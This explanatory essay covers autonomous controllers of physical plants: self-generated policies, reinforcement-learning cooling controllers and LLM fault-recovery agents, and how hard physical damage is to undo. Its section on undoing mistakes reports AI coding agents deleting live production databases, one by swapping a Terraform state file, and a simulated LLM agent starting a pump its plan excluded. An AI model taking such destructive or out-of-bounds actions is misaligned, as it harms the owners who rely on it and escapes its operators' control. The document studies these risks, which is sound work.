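# Autonomous controllers of physical systems: how self-generated policies and physical consequences change the risk

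## Self-managing controllers and the physical processes they run

A self-managing system is a computer system that runs from day to day on general guidance from people, who don't approve each step or, in more ambitious designs, write each rule. Companies first wanted such systems to look after software, such as servers, databases and office networks. The same methods can run a pump, a generator or a vehicle, where mistakes have different consequences. Suppose a self-managing system in a data centre wrongly classes a customer database as obsolete and deletes it. This may disrupt the business, but if someone kept a copy, staff can restore it, and no more of the database is lost while they look for the copy. If a similar system in a chemical plant wrongly closes the valve that lets cooling water into a reactor, the reaction keeps giving off heat. Reopening the valve within a minute probably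 prevents any harm, but after an hour the vessel may have burst, and it can't be restored from a copy.

The plant is a *cyber-physical system*, in which computers sense and control a physical process. The data centre's software is an *informational system*, whose immediate effects are changes to data, messages or computing services. If the deleted database held an airline's maintenance records, the deletion could still lead indirectly to physical damage.

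### The control loop

Most automatic control of machinery follows one pattern, which the US standards agency NIST describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property and sends the reading to a controller, the software or device that determines what the system does next. The controller compares the reading with a setpoint, or target value, and calculates a command. An actuator, such as a valve, motor or circuit breaker, turns the command into physical action. The process responds, the sensor takes a new reading, and the loop repeats. In the reactor, the setpoint might be 80 °C. If the thermometer reads 84 °C, the controller opens the cooling valve slightly further, more water flows, and some time later the reading falls to 81 °C.

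The controller can't set the temperature directly. It can only move the valve, and the temperature responds after a delay because heat takes time to travel through the steel and water.

The setpoint of one control loop sometimes comes from another loop above it. A supervisory program that has no connection to a valve therefore still moves it by changing a setpoint from 80 to 95. NIST gives cycle times for these loops ranging from milliseconds to minutes.

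A programmable logic controller (PLC) often sits near the bottom of the control stack. It is an industrial computer that repeatedly reads the sensors, runs the control logic and commands the actuators. PLCs handle local control both in single-site plants such as refineries and in systems spread over long distances, such as pipelines and power grids. One reason for automating is that people cannot reliably keep up with some processes. Yet NIST also calls human oversight essential in most safety-critical operations. These two requirements already conflict in an ordinary plant, and a controller that writes its own rules makes the conflict worse.

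A hazardous process may also have a trip system, which is automatic protection, separate from the controller, that brings the process to a safe state when it crosses a limit. In the reactor, the trip system would have its own thermometer and would cut off the feed of chemicals at perhaps 110 °C, regardless of the controller's commands. With luck, the plant then loses only a day's production if a cooling valve is wrongly closed. This protection depends on the trip system being separate. If the controller can change the 110 °C limit, or if both devices read the same faulty thermometer, the plant has only one safeguard, even though its owners think it has two.

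### Plant computing and office computing

All of this equipment is *operational technology* (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment, from factory lines to building ventilation. Much of it, according to NIST, grew out of putting ordinary computing into machinery that used to have mechanical controls. Ordinary computing and OT still differ in what counts as a failure. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with other American agencies and those of six allied countries, therefore distinguishes *security*, which concerns whether information stays confidential, intact and available, from *safety*, which concerns physical harm to people or property. An office manager mostly has to worry about security, but at a dam,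 a correctly encrypted command from a fully authorised controller can still drown someone.

Physical processes can also have stricter deadlines. A ten-minute delay in a payroll run is an inconvenience, but a relief valve that opens that late may give no more protection than one that stays shut.

Engineers commonly sort the equipment by the Purdue model, whose levels run from the machinery up to head office. The agencies list existing or possible uses of AI at each level.

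| Purdue level | What sits there | Uses of AI in the CISA guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Operators' screens and supervisory software for one process or line | Spotting early signs of equipment trouble and alerting operators |
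| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management, archives of plant data | Predicting maintenance needs, recommending actions to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | AI agents and large language models for business workflow; analysis of plant data; threat detection |

In the typical practice that CISA and its partners describe, the models near the equipment are narrow and predictive. Large language models (the kind behind chatbots) are used at the top, sometimes on data that staff have exported from the plant. This is somewhat reassuring, but typical practice can change, and setpoints pass from higher levels to lower ones. In one of the layouts that NIST describes, a control centre polls its field devices every few seconds or every minute and can send them new setpoints. An agent at level 4 with permission to revise a production target therefore has some influence over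 a valve at level 0, and the amount depends on what checks are applied at the levels between them.

### Running systems by policy

The idea of running computers by policy is older than any of the AI in that table. Boutaba and Aib's *Policy-Based Management* traces it to security models of the late 1960s. A *management policy* is a rule or learned mapping that specifies what a controller should do under given conditions. Policies are attractive because people can change them without rebuilding the system.

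The push toward self-management came from IBM, which worried that computing systems were getting too complex for people to administer. In 2001 its head of research, Paul Horn, proposed *autonomic computing*, named after the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious effort. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) turned the proposal into a design. Each managed element, such as a database or a printer, gets an *autonomic manager* that monitors the element and its surroundings, analyses the information, plans a response and executes the plan, using a shared store of knowledge throughout. This design adds a planning stage to the reactor's control loop.

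Kephart and Chess's worked example is an upgrade to an accounting system. Minutes after five new software modules are installed, automatic tests find faulty output in three of them. The system immediately reverts to the old version, and a diagnostic component then searches the logs for the module at fault. The design is sensible, but it depends on being able to restore the old version. This is so ordinary in software that Kephart and Chess do not argue for it, but a reactor has no old version to restore.

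InformIT's textbook chapter *Policy Definition and Usage Scenarios for Self-Managing Systems* formally defines a policy in terms of a system's behaviour. The state of a system S is the set of values its attributes have at a given moment. A behaviour of S is a series of states ordered in time, and B(S) is the set of all behaviours S is capable of. A policy is a set of constraints that marks out some subset of B(S) as acceptable. In practice, many policies are *event-condition-action rules*, which specify an action to take when an event occurs, if a condition holds. One of the chapter's examples is a rule to shut a system down if its temperature exceeds 95 °C. Written in full, the rule has a new temperature reading as its event, a reading above 95 °C as its condition, and shutting down as its action.

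The rule suits a server, because a server that is off cools down and does no harm. The same rule could cause a disaster if it were applied to the pump that circulates the reactor's cooling water, because stopping the pump when it runs hot would leave the reactor without cooling. Whether an action is safe depends on the machinery being controlled, so whoever or whatever writes the rule has to take that machinery into account.

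InformIT's chapter also distinguishes attributes that an administrator can set directly from *metrics*, which people can observe but can influence only indirectly. In the reactor, valve position is a setting and temperature is a metric. A policy can name an action, as the shutdown rule does, or set a bound on a metric. The chapter's example of a bound is to keep processor use below 50%; a plant's version might be to keep the reactor below 85 °C. Such a bound gives the system much more discretion than a shutdown rule because the system chooses how to meet it.

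Kephart and Chess expected autonomic systems to greatly reduce human errors, but also to greatly magnify the consequences of any error people made in specifying goals. They expected such errors to be very hard to trace. Fink and Frincke (2007), in *Autonomic Computing*, described a system that buys internet capacity for an online shop under a policy of spending as little as will cover the peak traffic projected from the past seven days. When the holidays arrive, the shop runs short of capacity even though the system has followed its policy exactly.

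They also objected to the vocabulary. They thought *autonomic* should mean that normal operation continues without intervention, and much of the IBM vision, such as systems that negotiate their own service agreements, seemed to them better described as *autonomous*. They argued that people should be sure they can bound the consequences before granting systems that much freedom. The bound is harder to state for a reactor than for an online shop, where it is a sum of money.

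### Devices that determine their own policies

Event-condition-action rules require somebody to predict the conditions and write the rules in advance, a weakness that matters more in the field than in a data centre. To address this, *Generative Policy model for Autonomic Management* proposes giving the managed system more latitude while keeping it consistent and compliant. The system writes or learns its own policy, called a *self-generated policy*, within guidance that people have given. Its methods for doing so range from filling in templates to machine learning.

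Military researchers wanted devices to produce their own security policies because experts who can write policies for all the devices in a coalition mission are hard to find in the field. *The Generative Policy Approach for Dynamic Collaboration in Coalition Environments* considers a surveillance mission that borrows resources from several allied forces, in a setting with autonomous vehicles and drones.

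This line of work raised the question of how to keep such devices from doing harm. In *How to prevent Skynet from forming*, Calo, Verma and colleagues (2018) asked how military systems could benefit from AI without ever turning on humanity, as the fictional Skynet does in the *Terminator* films. The researchers, from IBM, Purdue University and British and US Army defence laboratories, treated the danger as a problem of managing devices that manage themselves and set their own policies. They discussed mechanisms that could stop those devices from becoming malignant.

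The problem is less exotic than the film reference suggests. A device needs no hostility, and hardly any intelligence, to do damage with a policy it has generated itself. A rule that switches off a hot pump would be enough. Three of the same researchers later proposed a way to use self-generated policies for defense. In *Generating Client Side Policies for Cyber-Physical Safety*, Verma, Calo and colleagues (2019) proposed that internet-connected cyber-physical systems should generate policies to protect themselves, so that an intruder could not exploit their physical weaknesses.

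### Two routes to damage, and matters of degree

A *direct path* to damage is one where the controller itself commands the equipment that does the damage, as when it closes the cooling valve. An *indirect path* is one where the controller changes information, services or loads, and people or other equipment then produce the physical effect.

The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, draws a related distinction between physical AI systems, which have hardware that acts on their surroundings, and virtual ones such as hiring algorithms. It argues that an algorithm cannot itself perform a physical action, so some other mechanism has to inflict the harm. This is also true of a PLC's program, which needs equipment such as a valve to produce any motion. A better distinction depends on what stands between the controller's output and the motion. The path is direct if there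 is only equipment that carries out commands automatically, so a setpoint for a lower loop is on the direct path however many loops it passes through. The path is indirect if someone makes a further decision or some other system depends on what the controller changed.

NIST describes indirect arrangements without using that term. In some monitoring systems, the sensors have no connection to actuators. For example, a sensor reports that a server room is too hot, and control-centre staff switch on the auxiliary air conditioning. If the monitoring software wrongly filtered out that reading, the room would overheat without any controller having issued a command. In a larger example from the same guide, disruption of the microwave link that carries a power grid's monitoring and control signals causes a large generating unit to go offline and a substation to lose power. The resulting imbalance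 sets off a cascade of failures that could black out a large area, including its refineries and water treatment works.

Policies can conflict in the same indirect way. Fink and Frincke imagine an organisation whose systems disconnect from a shared network at any sign of a computer worm, while a partner relies on its services in real time. The rule may be reasonable for the organisation, but it would cut the partner off from those services.

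Software varies in its physical reach. Some only reads sensors. Other software advises an operator, adjusts a setpoint within a permitted band, or commands actuators directly, and in a badly designed plant it might even be able to alter the trip system. Software also varies in its freedom to write policy. Kephart and Chess expected this freedom to grow in stages, with automated functions first collecting information for administrators, then suggesting actions, and then making low-level decisions, leaving people with fewer and more general ones. Software can have physical reach without the freedom to write policy, or the reverse. A household thermostat fully controls a boiler but has no freedom to change its policy. A language model that drafts maintenance plans at head office may have a lot of freedom, but it affects only a document until a technician acts on it.

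Research is now advancing both at once. *Physical AI* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses that name for artificial systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback, but acknowledges that the field has not agreed on a definition. The thermostat presumably would not qualify, because it has no model of the house. However, engineers can read a fixed rule like the thermostat's and test it before a plant starts up. A controller that writes its own rules during operation may close a valve because of a rule no engineer has seen.

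## How a system generates its own management policies

A controller that writes its own rules starts from something people gave it, such as a form for the rules, a quantity to minimise or a description of the plant, and works out the rest. Researchers and companies have tried rule generators, reinforcement learning and, most recently, language-model agents. These methods differ in how much people specify and when the policy can change, and some produce policies that are far easier for an engineer to read.

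### Context, generator and trigger

The work on military coalitions by the IBM and army researchers relies on rule generators. *Federated Learning for Coalition Operations* (Verma, Calo and colleagues, 2019) divides the human guidance into two parts. The first describes the context and usually contains an *interaction graph*, which lists the types of device or service a given device can expect to meet and the attributes each type should have. A drone's graph might include cameras, ground vehicles and radio relays, each with an owner and a trust rating. The second part is a *policy generator*, which defines the language in which the device can write policies about those attributes. The simplest generator is a template, a rule with blanks in it.

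A device with this guidance monitors the system for changes of context, typically another device joining, leaving or taking on a different role. When such a change occurs, it runs the generator on the new attributes and adopts the resulting policy.

Verma and colleagues use the method to manage the training data that allied forces share for AI models. One of their templates accepts or rejects data if the source's trustworthiness exceeds a threshold and the data has a particular label. When a new ally joins, the program that collects the data can fill in the template for that ally, and if it fills it in badly, some poor data gets into a model.

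The case for letting devices write their own policies rests mostly on the number of contexts they face. In *Synthetic Ground Truth Generation for Evaluating Generative Policy Models*, Cunnington, White and de Mel (2019) built a test dataset from six weather conditions with five levels each, four kinds of terrain and two kinds of mission, which gives 125,000 combinations. They argue that no human operator could write policies for every device in every such context in time. In one of their examples, an autonomous vehicle moves to a street where its camera can see pedestrians. It writes a policy stating that it can now answer requests about them, and shares the policy so that other devices can send such requests to it.

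### A pump station writes a rule

The same procedure works on machinery. Take an invented station with two pumps that keep rainwater out of a road underpass. The water collects in a pit, a sensor measures its depth, and an existing rule runs both pumps whenever the depth exceeds 1.5 metres. The engineers expect to add equipment over the years, so they let the station write rules for new sensors. Their interaction graph includes pumps, depth sensors and *condition sensors*, a general type for anything that monitors the health of a machine. Each condition sensor has a reading, an alarm limit, a trust rating and the name of the machine it monitors. The engineers also supply a template:

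```
if (sensor.reading > sensor.alarm_limit) and (sensor.trust > 0.8)
then stop sensor.machine
```

Until now, every condition sensor at the station has been a motor thermometer. A contractor then fits a vibration sensor, which the station has never had before, to pump 2. The sensor joins the network and reports its attributes, including an alarm limit of 7 millimetres per second. Its trust rating is 0.9, so it passes that test. The context has changed, and the station fills in the template and adopts the result:

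```
if (pump_2.vibration > 7 mm/s)
then stop pump_2
```

On most days this is a good rule, because a pump that shakes badly can wreck its bearings. In a storm, however, the water carries branches and grit into the pumps while both of them are running flat out. Pump 2 is then most likely to exceed the limit just when the underpass most needs it. The rule stops the pump and the water rises, perhaps with cars already in the underpass. The engineers would gladly have sacrificed a pump to prevent that, but their guidance failed to mention the depth of the water:

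```
if (pump_2.vibration > 7 mm/s) and (pit.depth < 1.5 m)
then stop pump_2
```

The omission had hardly mattered with thermometers, since a motor that hot would soon have burned out anyway. But a shaking pump may have hours of useful work left. The station applied the template correctly, but the template was adequate only for the sensors its writers had in mind.

### Grammars that exclude some rules

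An *answer set grammar* is a more elaborate generator that can form many different rules and exclude the unacceptable ones. In *Generative Policies for Coalition Systems*, Bertino, Russo and colleagues build it from a context-free grammar and logical constraints attached to that grammar. The context-free grammar, the kind used to define programming languages, sets the syntax of a policy, such as "if", a condition, "then" and an action. The constraints determine which well-formed policies are valid in a given context. Adding the set of facts about the current context, C, to the grammar, G, gives G(C). Its language, L(G(C)), is the set of policies that the device can adopt in that context.

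At the pump station, an engineer could add a constraint excluding any rule that stops a pump without checking the depth. The vibration rule would still be grammatical, but the station couldn't adopt it.

The engineer could also leave the constraints to a learning program. Bertino and colleagues keep the syntax fixed, because people already know it, and learn the constraints from examples. Each example pairs a policy s with a context C, and is positive if the policy is valid in that context and negative otherwise. The program searches the permitted constraints for a set H that fits all the examples. H fits if s belongs to L(G(C) : H), the language of the grammar with H added, for every positive example and no negative one. The program might learn a constraint about depth from a negative example that pairs the vibration rule with a storm, but somebody would have to supply that example, and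 the records of a dry year wouldn't contain one.

*AGENP* (Calo and colleagues, 2019) puts these grammars into a framework for creating, monitoring and adapting policies. As Bertino and colleagues describe it, the managing organisation supplies the syntax, goals and high-level constraints, and the device can generate only policies that comply with them. The framework records decisions, actions and their effects. If the system misses its goals or the context changes, the framework can learn new constraints from that history and use them to generate new policies. The learned constraints an engineer reviewed last month may therefore be out of date.

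The researchers expect generated policies to be checked before devices adopt them. In *Research Challenges in Dynamic Policy-Based Autonomous Security*, Calo, Bertino and colleagues (2017) wanted these policies to be validated, consistent and free of conflicts, and treated how to achieve this as an open research problem. A component of the later framework checks policies for consistency, relevance, redundancy and gaps in coverage.

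A consistency check could catch the vibration rule, because in a storm it contradicts the existing rule that runs both pumps. But as Bertino and colleagues point out, whether two policies conflict can depend on the context. The check would miss this conflict if it considered only the conditions on the dry afternoon when the contractor installed the sensor. Checking every combination of depth and vibration would find it, and is feasible here because the rules are explicit logic. Someone would still need to specify which rule takes precedence.

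Bertino and colleagues also tested the learner on a public dataset of requests for access to computer resources and the decisions on them. It learned some policies correctly but got others wrong. One rule was based on the ages of the user and the resource, a pattern that might hold only in the examples. Another did not properly specify whom it covered, and a third treated "not applicable" as a decision. The researchers suggest adding background knowledge and restrictions to prevent such errors, but warn that background knowledge can cause errors too. For example, if a few database administrators have a certain permission, a learner given information about job roles may grant it to all of them.

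Such mistakes are at least easy to find by reading the rule. An engineer can see in a few seconds that the pump station's rule does not include depth.

### Learning a policy from a reward

In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns from data or trial and error which actions earn the most reward. People specify what the controller can measure, which settings it can change, a numerical reward, and sometimes limits. They don't write rules such as "if the water is warm, start the second chiller". Instead, the system learns a policy π, a mapping from measurements to settings, to maximise the expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much later rewards count. The policy changes whenever the system retrains, which may happen once before installation or every day.

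The best-known industrial case is the cooling of Google's data centres. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings to the operators. The operators liked the advice but found that carrying it out took too much effort, so the next version controlled the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a cycle that repeats every five minutes. The system collects readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how possible combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system picks a combination that satisfies its safety constraints, and the local control system checks that combination again before carrying it out.

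The operators set the boundaries and could take back control at any time. DeepMind had also restricted the controller to a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to around 30%. These figures and safeguards date from August 2018, and Google may well have changed the system since.

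*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count the data-centre controller as confirmed reinforcement learning. To do so, it would require a public primary source showing that the controller went beyond predictive control, in which a system uses a model to forecast the results of its options and picks the best. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) comes close to being such a source. Its team, from DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane, states that their core algorithm is similar to the one used in the data centres. The label matters less for safety than it might seem, because the settings come from learned predictions either way.

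Luo and colleagues are also much more specific about how their controller, BCOOLER, generates a policy. They tested it on the chillers of a university campus and of a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The reward was the energy used in each five-minute step, with a minus sign. At every step the controller does the following:

1. It reads 50 measurements and generates about 100,000 candidate actions. Each is a combination of 12 settings that respects 59 fixed constraints.
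2. For each candidate, a group of neural networks predicts the energy use and 24 further quantities that must stay within limits.
3. It discards the candidates that might break a limit. The test is μ + ασ ≤ u, where μ is the average prediction, σ measures how much the networks disagree, α sets the degree of caution and u is the limit.
4. From the remaining candidates it usually chooses the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for disagreement. Occasionally it favours a more uncertain candidate in order to learn from the result.

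The networks retrain every day on the data collected so far, so Tuesday's policy may differ from Monday's without anyone having edited it.

BCOOLER only recommended setpoints to the existing controls, and the building management system could alter an action before passing it on. According to the *Survey*, BCOOLER also handed control back to the ordinary rule-based controller if it found no safe action. In three-month trials that alternated daily between BCOOLER and Trane's controller, BCOOLER used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, while keeping within its limits about as often. This is decent evidence, particularly since the team had tuned Trane's controller beforehand, but it comes from two field experiments, not years of routine use.

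A chemical plant in Japan that makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, provides the longer record. Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control equipment, developed a reinforcement-learning algorithm called FKDPP with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018. Yokogawa (2022) announced that the algorithm had controlled a distillation column at the plant for 35 consecutive days. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* explains that changes in temperature, heat or the incoming mixture can affect both quality and energy use. The algorithm had to account for many sensors and valves, but could produce a robust policy after relatively few learning trials. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, officially adopted the system after it had been in control there for almost a year.

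Yokogawa describes this as direct control of the plant, which is more authority than BCOOLER had. The company reports that, compared with manual control, the system eliminated off-specification product and cut steam use by 40%. BCOOLER's savings were measured against another automatic controller, so the two results can't be compared directly. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that the system remains in use at the Yokkaichi plant. Most of this evidence comes from the vendor, and Yokogawa also sponsored Control Global's coverage. Still, a customer that keeps a controller running for years presumably finds that it works. The record covers one part of one plant and doesn't establish how the policy would behave in a state it has never encountered.

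### Language models that plan a recovery

A reinforcement-learning controller needs a lot of experience of its plant, but faults are rare, so it has few chances to learn how to handle them. Language models can work from the plant's documents instead. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier systems that adjusted heating and ventilation directly or wrote fragments of control code at an operator's request, and presents a new one that plans how to recover from a fault.

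Here, people supply much more than a reward. They build a graph of the plant's equipment, operating states, equations and limits, and they provide a simulator, acceptance tests and a fallback. Conventional software detects the fault. One language-model agent then chooses a path from the faulty state to an acceptable one, and another turns the path into commands or new setpoints. The simulator runs these, and ordinary code checks the result. If the proposal fails, the agents get the reasons and try again. After a fixed number of failures, or when time runs out, control passes to the fallback.

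The language model writes a plan for each fault as it occurs, and may write a different one the next time the same fault happens. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) insist that the model should propose actions but never have the authority to execute them. They consider language models unsuitable as direct controllers because the models may invent component names or exceed a valve's limits.

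The published results, from June 2026, come entirely from simulation. The researchers used two small OpenAI models, chosen for speed and cost, on a set of mixing tanks and on a chemical reactor with three conventional control loops. They tested each fault ten times with each model.

| Simulated fault | Successes, GPT-4.1-mini | Successes, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks: failed pump | 10 | 10 |
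| Tanks: degraded pump | 10 | 5 |
| Tanks: clogging | 10 | 10 |
| Tanks: faulty sensor | 10 | 6 |
| Tanks: leak | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: fouled cooling surfaces | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor: degraded pump | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 | 4 |

Some of the successes required trade-offs. When fouling reduced the reactor's cooling, opening the coolant valve further eventually stopped helping. The agents instead lowered the inflow of chemicals, which reduced the heat from the reaction but also lowered production.

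With the degraded pump in the tanks, GPT-4o-mini always switched on the required equipment but also kept starting the main pump, which the plan for that fault excluded. In all, 71 of its 184 activations were wrong. Vyas and colleagues attribute this to the model adding its own common sense to the formal specification. With the faulty sensor, the model chose a bypass when the normal route was still usable. With the stuck cooling valve, it never recovered from a rejected proposal within the five retries allowed.

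A failure on the reactor didn't necessarily endanger the simulated plant, because the researchers counted every use of the fallback as a failure. Both models are far behind the best ones of late 2026, so the success rates are a poor guide to what current models could do. Speed may remain a limit for longer than accuracy. A full run took between half a minute and a minute on average, which is acceptable for slow processes but too slow where a controller has milliseconds to react. The tutorial also advises against using language models where existing rules already cover the faults.

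### Where errors enter

People can leave something out of the guidance, as the pump station's engineers did. Luo and colleagues found in their work with real buildings that a facility manager could easily tell whether a situation broke a constraint, but had great difficulty listing all the constraints in advance. One temperature limit turned out to involve nested minimums and maximums over six quantities, some of which could change over time. Adding more constraints didn't always help, because they sometimes combined to leave the controller with no permitted action. The team then had to work out with the manager which ones were necessary.

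Unforeseen contexts are harder to handle, because more careful guidance on the known cases doesn't cover them. Verma and colleagues propose that when a change goes beyond the training examples, people or systems may need to collect new data and learn a revised generator. This works only if something detects that the context is new. The pump station registered the vibration sensor as one more condition sensor, so nothing triggered it to stop. Simulation has a similar limit, since Vyas and colleagues' simulator can test a recovery plan only against faults that someone has already modelled.

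Reinforcement learning also depends on a *proxy objective*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. BCOOLER's owners wanted comfortable buildings, durable equipment and low bills, but its reward measured only energy. Their other goals had to be written as constraints, and the controller had no incentive to protect anything left out of both the reward and the constraints. Its predictions also covered only a fixed period ahead, so it couldn't account for damage that built up later. The researchers recognised this problem with the order in which the chillers switch on and off, which affects how evenly they run over several weeks, so they didn't let BCOOLER control it. Nothing in their results suggests that BCOOLER harmed the equipment, although a three-month trial would be unlikely to reveal slow wear.

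A system with a perfect objective may still have a wrong model of the plant. BCOOLER's early training data came from the rule-based controller, which had kept many settings the same, so the networks could predict energy use quite accurately from the state of the plant without using the settings. The usual measure of prediction error therefore didn't reveal that the networks were nearly useless for choosing a setting. The team found the fault by changing a chiller's temperature setpoint by half a degree in the networks' inputs and comparing the predictions with what engineers expected. Without cooling engineers to consult, the team might have missed it.

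An accurate model can become inaccurate as the plant changes. Scale and dirt reduce a chiller's efficiency over months or years, and cleaning restores it at once. Temperature sensors gradually lose their calibration, and their readings jump when a technician resets them. During BCOOLER's trials, engineers also made several changes to the software that passed its commands to the equipment. Daily retraining helps the controller keep up with such changes, but it also makes the current policy different from the one tested last month.

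Language-model agents can change even if the plant stays the same, because a cloud provider may alter the model without notice. Vyas and colleagues recommend fixing the model version, logging it with every decision, and replaying a set of recorded faults before accepting each new version.

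## Why physical damage is harder to undo and to test for

A bad rule does no harm until a controller acts on it. If someone notices, they can often undo the harm and correct the rule. Both are much easier with data than with machinery, partly because computer scientists have worked on them for half a century.

### How software undoes its mistakes

Databases rely on the *transaction*, a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. Suppose a bank's computer is moving $100 between two accounts and fails after taking the money from the first. Along with each change, it saved the old and new balances in a log. When it restarts, it finds the unfinished transaction in the log and puts the $100 back. If the transaction had finished but a faulty disk had lost the result, the computer would use the same log to repeat the changes. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) compares the log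 to the string that Theseus unwound in the Labyrinth and followed back to the entrance after killing the Minotaur. Following the string did not bring the Minotaur back to life, and restoring a computer's records likewise does not repair physical damage.

Once a transaction is complete, other people may rely on it, so Gray's remedy is a *compensating transaction*, which offsets the mistake without erasing it. For example, an employer who has underpaid someone makes a second payment. Accountants did the same on paper for centuries, adding a correcting entry and leaving the wrong one in the books. A stock exchange can even cancel a trade at an obviously mistaken price, because the trade is still mostly a record of who owes what to whom. If data is lost, staff can restore a backup and use the log to redo everything since.

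Gray calls changes of this kind *protected* actions, which a system can undo, and contrasts them with *real* actions, which can't be undone. His examples of real actions are operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings. In an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, he also mentioned drilling a hole in metal and firing a missile. He saw a similar difficulty in databases that keep every past version of a record, since it was unclear how they should represent a command to the rods of a nuclear reactor. Such a database can keep the rods' earlier positions indefinitely, but it can't undo what has happened in the reactor since then.

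### A deleted database

In February 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of an online course platform. The platform's owner, Alexey Grigorev, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, and Fortune (2026) also reported it.

Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up another website on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, where the course platform also ran. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure based on a file listing what already exists. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform treated the cloud as empty and began building duplicates. He stopped it, told the agent to delete the duplicates, and meanwhile copied the old file across. Without his noticing, the agent replaced the current file with the old one, which listed the course platform. It then used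 Terraform to destroy everything in that file.

The command deleted two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, along with the automatic backups. Grigorev paid for faster support, which added about 10% to his cloud costs, and AWS found a copy that he couldn't see. It restored the database 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. The nightly backup had run at 2 a.m. and the deletion happened at about 11 p.m., so some of that day's homework may have been missing, although Grigorev doesn't mention any loss. His service was down for a day, but no more data was lost during the wait.

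*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring a system exactly. A full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever took the action must be able to write that state back without help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Grigorev was lucky to recover his data, because he needed AWS both to find the copy and to restore it. Until it did, he had to consider that the records of his older courses might be gone for good.

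Actions in software can be undone only where someone has built a way to undo them. At the hosting company Railway, customers who deleted stored data on the website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but deletions through the programming interface (API) took effect at once. An AI agent used the API to delete a customer's live database. Railway recovered all the data and then extended the 48-hour window to the API, according to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents with persistent memory, calls rollback the rarest capability among the systems it covers, and the ability to undo external effects, such as payments, is rarer still.

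### What a plant can't restore

A burst reactor vessel fails all three of Waghmare and Sufi's conditions. The plant's archive may hold every temperature and pressure reading until the vessel burst, but those readings leave out nearly everything else about it. Even a perfect description would be little help, because no command can return the steel to its earlier state. A database can be restored because its value lies in data that another disk can hold equally well. The vessel's owners have to buy a new one, which is compensation in Gray's sense, and may lose months of production while they wait.

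The chemicals that escaped have meanwhile mixed with air or river water. Crews may be able to collect some of them, but not what the neighbours have already breathed in. Doctors can treat an injured worker, and the company can pay damages, but neither will restore a lost hand.

Many physical actions are reversible. An operator can reopen a valve, and a room that is too warm will cool down. Undoing an action becomes difficult when something breaks, burns or escapes, or when someone gets hurt.

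### What recovery is worth

A simple formula shows how much the chance of recovery matters:

expected loss = p(1 − d)[(1 − r)L + c]

In the formula, p is the chance that the controller takes a harmful action in some period, and d is the chance that someone or something catches the action in time to prevent the harm. L is the loss from an uncaught action, r is the share of that loss that recovery can restore, and c is the cost of the recovery. The formula multiplies the chance of an uncaught harmful action by the sum of the unrecovered loss and the cost of recovery.

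Suppose a database and a machine have the same illustrative inputs, p = 0.01, d = 0.5 and L = $1 million. The database has good backups, so r = 0.98 and c = $20,000. An uncaught mistake causes $20,000 in permanent loss and $20,000 in recovery costs, so the expected loss is 0.005 × $40,000 = $200. The machine's owner can salvage a tenth of the value at no cost, so r = 0.1 and c = 0. The expected loss is 0.005 × $900,000 = $4,500, which is 22.5 times as much.

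These inputs are hypothetical, but they show how much better the machine's other protections would have to be to make up for the lack of a backup. To bring $4,500 down to $200, the owner would have to catch about 98% of harmful actions instead of half, or reduce their frequency from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2,250.

In practice the inputs also affect each other. Late discovery usually lowers r, and a physical process may also lower d by imposing a deadline for catching the mistake. The $4,500 average can mislead too, because the machine's owner usually pays nothing and occasionally pays $900,000, which might close a small firm. If L includes a death, any payment to the family does not count toward r.

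*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) estimates something close to r before an AI agent acts. The program looks for steps that would reverse the proposed action and scores the action from 0 to 1. An action with an exact inverse scores close to 1, one that can be reversed for a fee scores lower, and an irreversible one scores 0. A sequence of actions gets the score of its least reversible step. If an agent proposed to adjust a setpoint, start a pump and vent a tank into the air, the sequence would score 0 because the venting can't be reversed, even if the first two steps could be reversed easily.

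Kang and colleagues tested a version that blocks any change scoring below 0.8 in simulated customer-service tasks. It improved results in only 8 of 18 combinations of AI model and task type, and it often made the stronger models worse. The results measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so the blocking may have been more useful than they suggest. Such a rule would be unworkable in a chemical plant, because the plant's purpose is to turn raw materials permanently into something else.

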